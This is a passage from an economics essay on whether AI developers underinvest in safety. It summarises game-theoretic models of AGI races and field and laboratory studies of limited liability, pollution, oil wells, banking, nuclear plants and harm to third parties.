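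The table doesn't cover people who would accept no risk of extinction, whatever the benefit. Such people may exist, but Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, came to accept a small risk. Some physicists on the project, which built the first atomic bombs, feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Compton at first thought it better to live under the Nazis than to take any chance of ending humanity, but he later set a limit of about three in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the project went on.

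Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, tells this story and calls the precision of that number pure fantasy. The physicists' real uncertainty was whether their model of the explosion was right, and he suggests that 1 per cent might have been a more realistic estimate of the risk. An early hydrogen bomb test was two and a half times as powerful as predicted because the designers had misjudged one ingredient of the fuel. Compton's decision fits both diagnoses, since he was willing to accept some risk of extinction for the sake of winning and may also have had little idea how large the risk was.

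The wish to survive can even push a developer to go faster. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, wrote that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might make the difference between dying of old age and living more or less for ever. A seventy-year-old executive who believes this would see a risk of death in delay too. Jones reports a similar finding from his earlier work, that if AI lowers mortality, it can be worth accepting fairly large risks to get it.

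### If a rival would kill everyone anyway

So far, our company has been the only one creating the danger. Barnett asked why fully rational and informed developers would race, and several economists have since studied models of such developers. Most of these models are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals who are each ready to deploy AGI. With probability π it is safe and the first to deploy wins a prize V. Otherwise both suffer a loss D. Deploying costs I. If the winner takes everything, a player who deploys can expect

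πV − (1 − π)D − I

and a player who lets the rival deploy can expect

−(1 − π)D

The loss from a catastrophe is the same on both lines, so it cancels out. Deploying is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose AGI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, deploying it costs 1 and a catastrophe costs each player 100. A player will deploy for any prize above 1.1, although deploying has a negative expected value if the prize is below 12.2. If the catastrophe costs 1,000 instead, the prize would have to exceed 112 to justify the risk, but the player will still deploy for any prize above 1.1. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

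This depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't, at the same moment and with the same odds of disaster. A player who could delay the launch by standing aside would have a reason to do so. Tan defends the assumption on the grounds that he models a race already under way. He contrasts his model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the risk outweighs the advantage of being first.

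He also considers the case where each developer thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's, although at most one of them can be right. The gain from deploying first then increases by D, the harm from a catastrophe, times the difference between the two probabilities of success. If a developer thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of getting AGI right and its rival only 80 per cent, a harm of 100 adds 10 to the value of going first, and a harm of 1,000 adds 100. So the worse such a developer thinks extinction would be, the sooner it deploys.

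In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model rational firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but takes time. Below a critical market size, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms. Above it, they race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it raced, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

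Developers would also benefit from being able to commit themselves to moving more slowly. If one firm can do this convincingly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that this gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation. It would also explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it.

Economic theory doesn't settle how the number of competitors affects the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed, which raises the risk. In his earlier model, Polborn found that the danger is greatest with two rivals if they value victory much less than survival. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses. Being stricter than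 that makes nobody safer and lowers a player's chance of winning, so all the players match the loosest restrictions. With more players, a slight loosening is less likely to decide who wins, so each has less reason to try it. A single developer would also be safer than two, because it has nobody to beat. If a small technical lead is decisive enough, the players drop all restrictions even though they value victory at almost nothing compared with survival.

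In Tsoy's model, by contrast, competition gives the firms that use an AI model an extra reason to be careful, because an accident at one firm, such as a travel agency, puts it at a disadvantage to its rivals. That reason doesn't apply to an accident that would hurt all the firms equally, as extinction would.

Even for the small accidents that Tsoy studies, stronger competition can reduce total spending on safety by cutting the agencies' profits. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay the model's supplier for more safety work because it protects them all, but each negotiates its own fee, so they never make the extra payment.

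### When shared danger restrains both firms

The best support for Barnett's view is Fudenberg and Koh (2026). *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that continuously choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms care only about profit, yet they sometimes hold back without any government telling them to.

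Whether two rival firms race or hold back depends on the size of the risk. Suppose their profits grow by 4 per cent a year if both race and by 2 per cent if both slow to the pace of safety research. If racing brings a constant risk of disaster below 2 per cent a year, restraint cannot last, because each firm would do better by racing whatever the other did. Above 2 per cent, restraint can last, but so can racing until the risk passes a second threshold. That threshold is 3 per cent if a firm's own progress raises its profits by 6 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 2 per cent. Above it, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

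So the fear of a shared disaster can restrain selfish firms, and Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint is easier if the firms also count some of the losses to society. Executives who counted the risk to their own lives would presumably be more careful too. But the firms in the example would still race if the risk were 1.9 per cent a year, which adds up to a 17 per cent chance of disaster within a decade. That gamble might be reasonable for their shareholders, but few other people would accept it.

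Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result with simpler mathematics. Suppose that building superintelligence causes doom with probability q, that doom is a loss of D, and that winning the race is worth W. If the other side pauses, building is worthwhile only if

(1 − q)W > qD

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, each side would rather pause when the other does only if the risk of doom is above 10 per cent. Even then, if the other side builds, building is the better reply, because losing to a rival's safe AI is worse than an even chance of winning. An agreement to pause would therefore be in both sides' interest above that level of risk, but each would need to be able to check that the other was keeping it. Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint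 harder, because a firm that can hide a new model until release can build up a lead before its rival reacts.

We don't need any precedent to accept these results. They show that Barnett's observation isn't enough to defeat the externality argument, because developers can know the risk, want to live and still take too little care. But they also show that the argument doesn't prove that any actual company takes too little care, since selfish firms sometimes restrain each other.

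Which of these cases we are in depends on what a few executives believe and want. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have each put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If they also think doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, each should prefer a pause that everyone observes. They might go on building because they expect others to, because they trust their own safety work more than their rivals', or because they want very badly to win. An economist could build a consistent model of each motive, but would have to study the executives to find out which model is right.

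## Field studies of polluters, banks and nuclear plants

Shavell's model predicts that firms take too little care when they can't pay for the harm they cause. To test this on real firms, economists look for a new rule that changed how much some firms could lose but did not affect similar firms. They measure how each group's behaviour changed and take the difference between the two changes, a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing rich firms with poor ones isn't enough, because a rich firm may also have newer equipment and better managers.

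### A ruling that protected parent companies

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found a rule of this kind in the American law on toxic waste. The Superfund law, which Congress passed in 1980 after chemicals seeped out of a landfill at Niagara Falls, makes the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up, even if the site has since closed. The average cleanup costs $43 million, and some cost more than the polluter owns. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $2.1 billion from Chemtura, but both companies filed for bankruptcy and the agency recovered only a fraction.

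Many plants belong to a subsidiary, a company owned by another company, its parent. Before 1998, American courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay for a subsidiary's pollution if the subsidiary couldn't. In some regions a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Elsewhere it was liable only if it had abused the legal separation between the two companies, for example to commit fraud. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent isn't liable for ordinary supervision of a subsidiary, but is liable if it ran the polluting plant itself. The ruling reduced what parents in the stricter regions could lose when a subsidiary went bankrupt, and changed little for parents elsewhere.

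Akey and Appel followed the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They controlled for anything that affected all the plants of one parent, or all the users of one chemical, in a given year. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the other plants. In the same regions, plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a local boom or a change in public attitudes is unlikely to explain the rise.

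Output and employment at the plants hardly changed, but the firms cut back on what Shavell calls care. Their plants made 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to production processes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment or piping. The number of improvements to record-keeping and maintenance schedules, which probably cost less, did not measurably change.

The increase was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts. The theory predicts this, because a parent's liability matters only once the subsidiary has run out of money. After the ruling, subsidiaries also became about one percentage point more likely to have a credit score that signals a high risk of late payment, from an average of 4.3 per cent. Parents may have left less money in their subsidiaries because a bankruptcy would now cost the parents less.

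Investors seem to have understood the value of the protection. Shares in parent companies with many plants in the stricter regions rose roughly 1 per cent in the days after the Supreme Court heard the arguments. The shares didn't rise again when the Court announced its decision, perhaps because investors had already inferred the outcome from the judges' questions.

The results cover thousands of plants, but the law varied only between eleven court regions, so a coincidence in a few regions could strongly affect them. Akey and Appel still found an increase when they left out each region in turn. Nearly 85 per cent of their records also show no ground pollution, which makes a percentage change awkward to define. Among plants that already polluted the ground before the ruling, the estimated increase was similar, at 7.5 to 9.6 per cent.

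The 5 to 9 per cent figure measures what happened when companies that already had some protection received more of it, not the total effect of limited liability on pollution. The subsidiaries' own assets were at stake both before and after the ruling, and another federal law still regulated waste at working plants.

Not everybody with little to lose behaves recklessly. Akey and Appel cite several studies that found no sign of firms taking bigger risks as they approached bankruptcy, and others that found firms did. A manager who expects to lose his job if the company fails may become more cautious, even though the shareholders would prefer a gamble.

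### Oil wells that nobody plugs

An old oil well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater until somebody plugs it. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, which many drillers can't afford. Of the 8,235 firms that produced oil or gas in Texas between 1996 and early 2002, a fifth took in less than $27,000 a year, and three fifths less than $251,000. When such a firm goes bankrupt, it leaves "orphan" wells for the state to deal with. The people at risk are often strangers to the firm. According to UC San Diego's *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*, more than 15 million Americans live within a mile of an oil or gas well.

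In 2001 Texas required drillers to insure against damage they couldn't pay for themselves. Insurers based premiums on a driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), so small firms with bad records could expect the highest premiums. Boomhower (2019) studied the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't delay buying insurance by choosing a late one. Boomhower could therefore compare small firms that already had to be insured with those that didn't yet have to be. The insured firms produced about 5 per cent less. In other years, renewing a licence had no measurable effect on production.

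The law also raised the share of firms that left the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points. Most of the firms that left were small, as the table shows for those that had been producing since before 1997.

| Drillers by size | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
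| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

(Each year runs from March to the following February.)

The environmental record improved at the same time. The number of wells abandoned by firms leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about three. The number of these orphan wells per lease that a departing firm had operated fell by 65 per cent. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 per cent, and almost all of the improvement came from small drillers. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 per cent per active drilling rig.

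The evidence is strongest for orphan wells, whose number dropped abruptly among small firms and much less among large ones. In Boomhower's simplest estimate for violations, the margin of error is about as large as the effect, but an estimate that gives more weight to firms with more leases is much more precise and finds a similar drop. The figure for blowouts is less certain because he had only statewide totals and couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual firms. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, he found that blowouts fell by 51 per cent.

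Some of this improvement came from firms taking more care, and some from the worst firms closing down. Both fit Shavell's model, which covers the choice of projects as well as care. When small firms gave up their wells, the better wells found new owners. Among the smallest three fifths of firms, 12.8 per cent of the most productive leases changed hands in the year the law took effect, compared with 3.9 per cent in the years around it. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests it may have been doing more harm than good. But insurance has costs too, so the law may also have closed some small firms that would have been profitable and safe.

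Trout concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that compulsory insurance can reduce harm, but he bases this on Boomhower's study, so it isn't independent support. His other examples are more mixed. Car insurers jointly funded an institute that develops safer technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. But critics have found insurers that set premiums too low to win customers, or that helped policyholders avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. Such insurers wouldn't close the gap in Shavell's model.

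Even with its insurance rule, Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells by 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that across 15 states, the money companies have set aside covers less than 2 per cent of the projected cost of cleaning up their wells. One company, Remnant, took over several hundred ageing wells that larger companies had drilled decades before, and filed for bankruptcy within four years.

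A large company can also avoid the cost of plugging an old well by selling it to a company that won't be able to pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman examined this in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, using records of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8 per cent of wells change hands in a typical year, and the least valuable ones tend to go to small firms. According to NBER's summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years after a sale than similar unsold wells.

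Many of these sales could be innocent, because a small firm with low running costs can keep an old well profitable for longer. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to keep producing, but total output was about the same for sold and unsold wells, so higher production doesn't seem to make up for the wells left unplugged. This comparison is weaker than the one in Boomhower's earlier study because companies choose which wells to sell and may sell those that would be hardest to plug.

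### What DuPont could expect to pay

DuPont was rich enough to pay for much of the damage it caused, so its case tests a different part of the externality argument. From 1951 to 2013, the company released PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, around its plant in West Virginia. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), Shapira and Zingales used internal documents from later lawsuits to work out what the company could have gained or lost by cleaning up.

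"Is Pollution Value-Maximizing? The DuPont Case" focuses on a meeting in May 1984. DuPont already knew that PFOA was toxic and accumulated in human blood. In 1981 it had monitored the babies of seven women who worked with the chemical, and two had been born with eye and nostril defects. It then moved its female employees out of the unit. In 1984 it found PFOA in the tap water of nearby towns. At the meeting, its executives considered stopping use of the chemical or installing an incinerator to reduce the pollution, but they decided to carry on as before, and the company more than doubled production.

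The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total, in 1984 dollars. Shapira and Zingales estimate that continued pollution would do $369 million of harm. They deliberately kept this estimate low by counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people who drank the most contaminated water. When everyone's costs are counted, the company clearly should have bought the incinerator.

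For the shareholders, the answer depended on what DuPont would have to pay and when. A company that cares only about profit goes on polluting if

B > π(L + R)

where B is what it saves by polluting, π is the chance that somebody will find out, L is what it would then pay in legal penalties, and R is what it would lose through damage to its reputation. DuPont eventually paid more than $1 billion, but most of that came in 2017, 33 years after the meeting. At the interest rate of 9.8 per cent that Shapira and Zingales use, the largest settlement, $670 million, was worth only about $31 million in 1984. All the legal penalties together were worth about $100 million. If we leave reputation aside, the incinerator would have paid for itself only if the chance of being caught was above 19 per cent.

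Shapira and Zingales doubt that the executives thought the chance of being caught was so high. DuPont was caught partly because the farmers whose cattle had died found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, and because managers hadn't realised that their private emails stayed on the company's servers. Chemical companies in general also appear to have kept quiet about risks. In 1991 the EPA let them report risks late without the full penalty, and received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

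If DuPont had expected to pay the whole $369 million as soon as the pollution was discovered, the incinerator would have been worthwhile at about a 5 per cent chance of discovery. Delay and lenient penalties made the harm cost DuPont less than it cost the people who suffered it. A lack of assets has the same effect for a small driller.

The decision was compatible with maximising profit, but we can't tell whether the executives made a calculation like this. The internal documents contain no estimate of the chance of being caught. They don't show that anyone meant to harm the neighbours either, and the memo about the meeting records a consensus that low levels of PFOA weren't a health hazard. Ignorance also played a part, although DuPont had chosen not to pay for studies that would have reduced it.

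The company was much more careful with its employees than with its neighbours. It set strict limits on employees' exposure, and the executives at the 1984 meeting heard that exposure inside the plant was within those limits. The memo contains no such assurance about the towns. This small piece of evidence fits the theory that firms take more care with people they deal with, who can sue, resign or complain, than with strangers.

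### Does reputation punish harm to outsiders?

A company that poisons a river might lose customers even if no court makes it pay. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly tested this in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). They measured how much companies' stock market value fell on news that they had broken environmental rules, and compared the loss with the fines, damages and cleanup costs. If customers and suppliers were turning away from the polluters, the loss in value should have been larger than those costs.

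The two were about the same size, so investors expected the companies to pay the legal penalties and not much else. By contrast, other research has found that when a company defrauds its customers or investors, the loss of reputation can cost it far more than the penalty. Cheated customers have a reason to go elsewhere, but most of a polluter's customers don't live where it pollutes.

The study covers only violations that became public, so it leaves out pollution that nobody discovered, and an average can hide large losses at a few companies. It also measures reputational losses only after a violation, so firms that behaved well because they feared a scandal don't appear in the data. Still, it is evidence against relying on reputation to protect strangers.

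Shapira and Zingales think that reputation works best when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain. In 1984, executives' careers were unlikely to suffer for something that newspapers would report twenty years later. By the time the news about PFOA came out, the executives from the 1980s had died, retired or avoided any mention in the press.

### Bankers with their own money at stake

Before the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks had double liability, which meant that if the bank failed, they could lose their shares and also have to pay up to the shares' face value. Shareholders in other banks had ordinary limited liability and could lose only their shares. Economists can compare the two groups to study what happens when owners have more to lose.

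Benjamin Esty's *The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking* (1998) compared banks under different liability rules in the early twentieth century. Banks with stricter liability held a smaller share of risky assets, and their value fluctuated less. They were also less likely to buy more risky assets after losing money. This last result is especially relevant because a bank that has lost most of its capital is nearly judgment-proof unless the law lets creditors seek more money from its owners.

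In *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001), Richard Grossman found that state banks whose shareholders had double liability generally took less risk than those with single liability, except in periods of widespread financial distress. The exception is important for anyone who hopes that liability will prevent disasters, because a banking system most needs careful banks in those periods. One possible reason is that a crisis also ruins the shareholders, who then can't pay the extra money they owe.

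The law didn't assign banks to the two groups at random, so some of the difference in risk may have causes other than double liability. States that insisted on double liability might also have had stricter inspectors or more conservative bankers.

In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran draw a better comparison from the marriage laws of nineteenth-century New England. They study bankers between 1867 and 1880, when a banker could lose his own property if his bank failed. Under the old laws, creditors could also take the property his wife brought into the marriage. New laws protected it, but only for couples who married after the change. Two bankers with equally rich wives could therefore have very different amounts at stake, depending on when they married.

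Banks run by men who had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital. They were more likely to break lending rules and to keep lending to customers who couldn't repay, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The difference was largest when the wife came from a wealthy family and the law therefore protected the most money. A tendency for careless people to marry later would not easily explain that pattern.

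Of these studies, this one most directly addresses how individual decision-makers act when their own stake changes. Unlike the drillers, the bankers were respectable members of small communities, and their neighbours often had money in the bank. Conscience and fear of disgrace may have made them more careful, but they still took more risk when they had less to lose.

But banking is an imperfect test of how firms treat strangers. When a bank fails, the people who lose money are mostly its depositors, who chose the bank and could in principle have asked for higher interest or moved their money elsewhere. In Shavell's model, well-informed customers can make even a judgment-proof firm careful. Bankers nevertheless responded to personal liability, which suggests that depositors couldn't see what the banks were doing or didn't react strongly enough to it.

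### Nuclear plants under new owners

The externality argument seems to predict that nuclear operators will underinvest in safety, because the Price-Anderson Act caps their liability far below the harm that the worst possible accident would do. From the late 1990s, when several states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of US reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged prices set by regulators, whereas the new owners made more money if they produced more electricity or cut their costs. Some politicians worried that the new owners would neglect safety.

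In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared reactors that changed owners with reactors that didn't, using measures such as fires, workers' exposure to radiation and events that could set off an accident. Safety didn't get worse at the reactors that changed owners, and it improved on some measures. These reactors also produced more electricity.

The likely explanation is that safety and profit went together. A reactor makes money only when it is running, and owners usually have to shut it down to repair a fault that might cause an accident. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months. An owner who cares only about income therefore has good reasons to maintain the reactor.

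Federal inspectors, who can close a plant, were also watching, and the industry has inspected its own members since Three Mile Island. If a serious accident at any American reactor exhausts the plant's own insurance, the owners of all the others have to contribute to the compensation, so each has a reason to worry about the least careful owner. The law caps what each owner pays, which weakens that reason but doesn't remove it.

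Hausman's study is therefore good evidence against the idea that a stronger profit motive always makes firms less safe. It is much weaker evidence about limited liability, because the cap applied to the reactors both before and after the sales. To test the cap's effect, we would need to know how safe the same owners would have been if they had faced the whole cost of an accident.

There were also no meltdowns in either group, so Hausman had to study smaller events. Preventing these probably helps prevent a disaster, since large accidents often begin with small faults. But some precautions, such as a stronger containment building or a better evacuation plan, do little for a plant's daily output and matter only if something goes badly wrong. A profit-seeking owner could be excellent at avoiding shutdowns and still spend too little on these precautions.

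### Direction and size

The studies of liability mostly had similar results. Firms or bankers who could lose less took less care, and Texas drillers became safer when the law made them insure against damage they couldn't pay for. A peculiarity of one industry can't easily explain this, because the studies cover chemical plants, oil wells and banks over more than a century, and the changes in liability came from a court, a state legislature and marriage law. Hausman's result doesn't contradict them, since the reactors' liability hadn't changed.

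None of these studies measures how far a firm will underspend on safety when the harm is many times larger than everything it owns. The 5 to 9 per cent increase in pollution came from a modest change in what a parent company could lose. To extrapolate from that to the full gap between what firms do and what would be best for everyone, we have to know how quickly risk rises as the amount a firm could lose falls.

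In the invented example based on Shavell's model, halving what the company has at stake doubles the risk of a catastrophe. With $800 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe costing $50 trillion, the company's risk is 62.5 times as high as it should be. If risk instead doubled only when the amount at stake fell by three quarters, the company's risk would be about eight times as high as it should be. Both versions are compatible with a 7 per cent increase in pollution after a court ruling. In the first, the ruling would have removed about 6.5 per cent of what the firm had at stake, and in the second about 13 per cent. Akey and Appel couldn't measure that percentage, so we can't tell from their result which version is right.

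The Texas figures are larger, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for very rare disasters either. Plugging a well costs more than a small driller has, though not thousands of times more, and an insurer can look up the driller's record of violations. No such record exists for very rare disasters. The frequency of ordinary pollution is also little help in estimating how much a dollar spent on care would reduce the chance of something that has never happened. We can infer the direction of the effect from the field studies, but any estimate of its size has to come from a model or a guess.

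### Why other markets look better

Most of these industries attracted researchers because something had gone wrong. Congress passed Superfund after a landfill poisoned a neighbourhood, and the PFOA documents became public only because farmers sued. Generalising from cases selected this way would make underinvestment in safety look more common than it is.

The philosopher Amanda Askell asks, in the abstract of a talk titled *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, why companies in other private markets don't cut corners on safety more often if competition might make AI developers do so. Her answer begins with three ordinary incentives to make safe products, which come from customers, liability law and regulation. Competition leads to too little spending on safety if these incentives are too weak, for example because buyers can't tell which products are safe.

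Her question is a good one for anyone who argues from past industries. Companies sell lifts, bread and ladders every day without much scandal, and a fair sample would include them. Economists also disagree about whether the problem is general. Shapira and Zingales cite a survey that asked leading financial economists whether maximising profit creates large costs for outsiders, and 47 per cent said no while 30 per cent said yes.

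Part of the answer is that firms in many of these markets mainly endanger their own customers. Trout's review finds that liability matters less for accidents to customers than for accidents to outsiders, because buyers already give firms a reason to be careful. In some cases the same precautions protect outsiders too. A plane crash may kill people on the ground, but it will almost certainly kill the passengers, so an airline that keeps its passengers safe also protects the people below at no extra cost. Nuclear plants are partly like this, since many faults that endanger the public also stop the plant from earning money. But a leaking landfill or an unplugged well can harm the neighbours for years without costing the owner anything.

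This suggests asking who bears the harm before asking whether an industry is typical. Bread and ladders are poor counterexamples to the externality argument because their makers have to bear losses from unsafe products themselves, and the argument is about losses that fall on others. A better counterexample would be an industry that could do great harm to strangers, had neither the money to pay for that harm nor a regulator to prevent it, and was careful anyway. Such industries may exist, but they would be hard to find, partly because governments tend to regulate dangerous industries and partly because researchers rarely study disasters that didn't happen.

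Selection also affects the studies differently. Akey and Appel included every plant that reported toxic releases and met their criteria, whether or not it had caused a scandal. Boomhower did the same with Texas drillers. Economists' choice of industries may exaggerate how common neglect is, but it doesn't invalidate the comparison between protected and unprotected plants. Journals might prefer studies that find an effect, which would be a separate reason for caution, though Hausman published a result contrary to the fears of the time.

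The DuPont case is different because Shapira and Zingales deliberately picked a single company, and they make no claim about how many others behave like it. They chose DuPont because it was rich, respected and known for thinking about the long term, so the usual theories of deterrence would have predicted good behaviour. The case shows that litigation, regulation and reputation can all fail together, even for a company with a great deal to lose.

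The DuPont case also shows why a market's clean record can be misleading. For decades, the plant's neighbors and regulators knew almost nothing about PFOA, so an economist looking for an example of a responsible manufacturer in 1990 could easily have chosen DuPont.

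## Laboratory markets in which trade harms outsiders

The behavioural premise is that companies give little weight to harm nobody charges them for. Economists can also test it without studying any industry, by paying people to trade in a laboratory and arranging for each trade to hurt an outsider. These experiments are observations of people, so the argument is still empirical. Someone who thinks AI developers are nothing like oil drillers can dismiss the field studies, but applying the laboratory results to AI requires assuming only that the people who run AI companies resemble other people.

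### Traders who ignored the damage

In *Externalities and Corrective Policies in Experimental Markets*, Plott (1983) asked whether a market in which trade harms outsiders behaves as textbooks predict. He noted that policy makers often found the prediction implausible because people care about one another.

Each of Plott's sessions had six buyers and six sellers, all students, who traded an imaginary good over several rounds. Plott paid buyers a set amount for each unit they bought and charged sellers a set cost for each unit they sold. Buyers kept the set amount minus the price they agreed, and sellers kept the price minus their cost. But every trade also reduced the earnings of all twelve people.

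Counting the damage, the group would have earned the most by making 13 trades a round, but the theory predicted 24 if nobody cared about the damage to others. Plott ran two sessions without any rule to limit the damage. In the last two rounds of each, the students made 24 trades every time but once, when they made 26. From the third round on, the damage on average exceeded the gains from trade, excluding the five-cent commission Plott paid each trader per trade. By then, one more trade cost every participant about four cents. The two people who made it could each come out a cent ahead, while the other ten lost 40 cents between them.

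Plott also tried three remedies. The first was a tax on sellers, equal to the damage from one more trade at the best quantity. It cut the number of trades to 13 or 14, and the students achieved 93 per cent of the possible gains. With 13 licences that sellers could buy and sell, students achieved 98 per cent, though many of them had traded in experiments before. A simple limit of 13 trades achieved only 34 per cent, because the trades went to whoever was quickest or luckiest rather than to those who gained most. As Pigou would have expected, the students responded to the damage once they had to pay for it.

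However, the people harmed were the other traders, who were causing the same harm themselves, and nobody was allowed to suggest trading less. Plott writes that people knew how their actions affected others, but his instructions attributed the damage to the "operating environment" and told participants to keep their own figures private. Some of them may not have thought they were hurting anyone.

### Money or a mouse

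In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people money to let a mouse die, and made the harm clear to them. Participants first watched a video of mice dying slowly from gas. They were told in the instructions that "the life of a mouse is entrusted to your care" (quoted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men*, 2013). The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the researchers bought and looked after the ones that participants saved.

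Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 46 per cent of the 124 people who decided alone let a mouse die for €10. In another group, a seller and a buyer bargained over how to split €20. If they agreed, they kept the money and the mouse died. Of these sellers, 72 per cent accepted €10 or less. In a market with nine sellers and seven buyers, the figure was 76 per cent, and The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) reports that the average price of a mouse's life there was €5.10.

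Falk and Szech concluded that markets weaken people's moral values. But people who decided alone chose only once, while traders had ten rounds, and a seller counted as willing if they accepted €10 or less in any round.

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. Students in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Some students bargained in pairs and others decided alone, and in each group some did so once and others ten times. As in the mouse experiment, students who bargained ten times were more willing to do harm than students who decided alone once, but the cause was the repetition, not the market.

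The low price of a mouse doesn't settle the dispute either, because when sellers outnumber buyers, competition can push down the price of anything, whatever the sellers think of it.

The dispute matters to anyone who believes that competition corrupts people who would otherwise be careful. The externality argument doesn't depend on that belief, since a company without rivals can also neglect harm to others. The more important finding for that argument is that nearly half of the people deciding alone took the €10. Repetition may matter too, because an AI company decides on one release after another.

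But many people refused the money. In one test in *Morals and Markets*, people deciding alone considered a range of sums, and 27 per cent of them refused even €50, according to a personal web page, *Markets Tempt*. Among those who bargained in pairs, 22 per cent never traded.

### Does competition make people worse?

One experiment can't tell us much about whether competition affects moral behaviour. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an experiment on the question, then ran them all online with 18,123 participants. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and received 10 pence for each. In the competitive version, they received another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen participant, which gave them a stronger reason to lie.

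On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person in the competition would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen person outside it about 52 per cent of the time. There was strong evidence that competition worsened behaviour in four designs and improved it in one. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly showed no clear effect.

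Huber and colleagues calculate that a single randomly chosen design could plausibly have shown anything from a medium-sized bad effect to a smaller good one. About half of the teams measured cheating, and most of the others measured donations or generosity, so the project bears only indirectly on trade that harms outsiders. Still, it offers little support for the idea that competition does much damage to people's character. The economic models of an AI race don't depend on that idea, because in them competition changes what a firm gains by being careless without changing how much it cares.

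### Buyers who pay to protect a stranger

Plott's students could not trade without doing harm. In the laboratory market of *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015), firms could either make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or spend more and reduce the harm. Many Swiss buyers and sellers persistently chose the less harmful product, and buyers paid extra for it.

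Trading in a market weakened participants' restraint somewhat, but they were still far from ignoring outsiders. The Swiss participants chose the fair option about 14 percentage points more often when deciding alone than as consumers in the market, and the gap was slightly larger in China.

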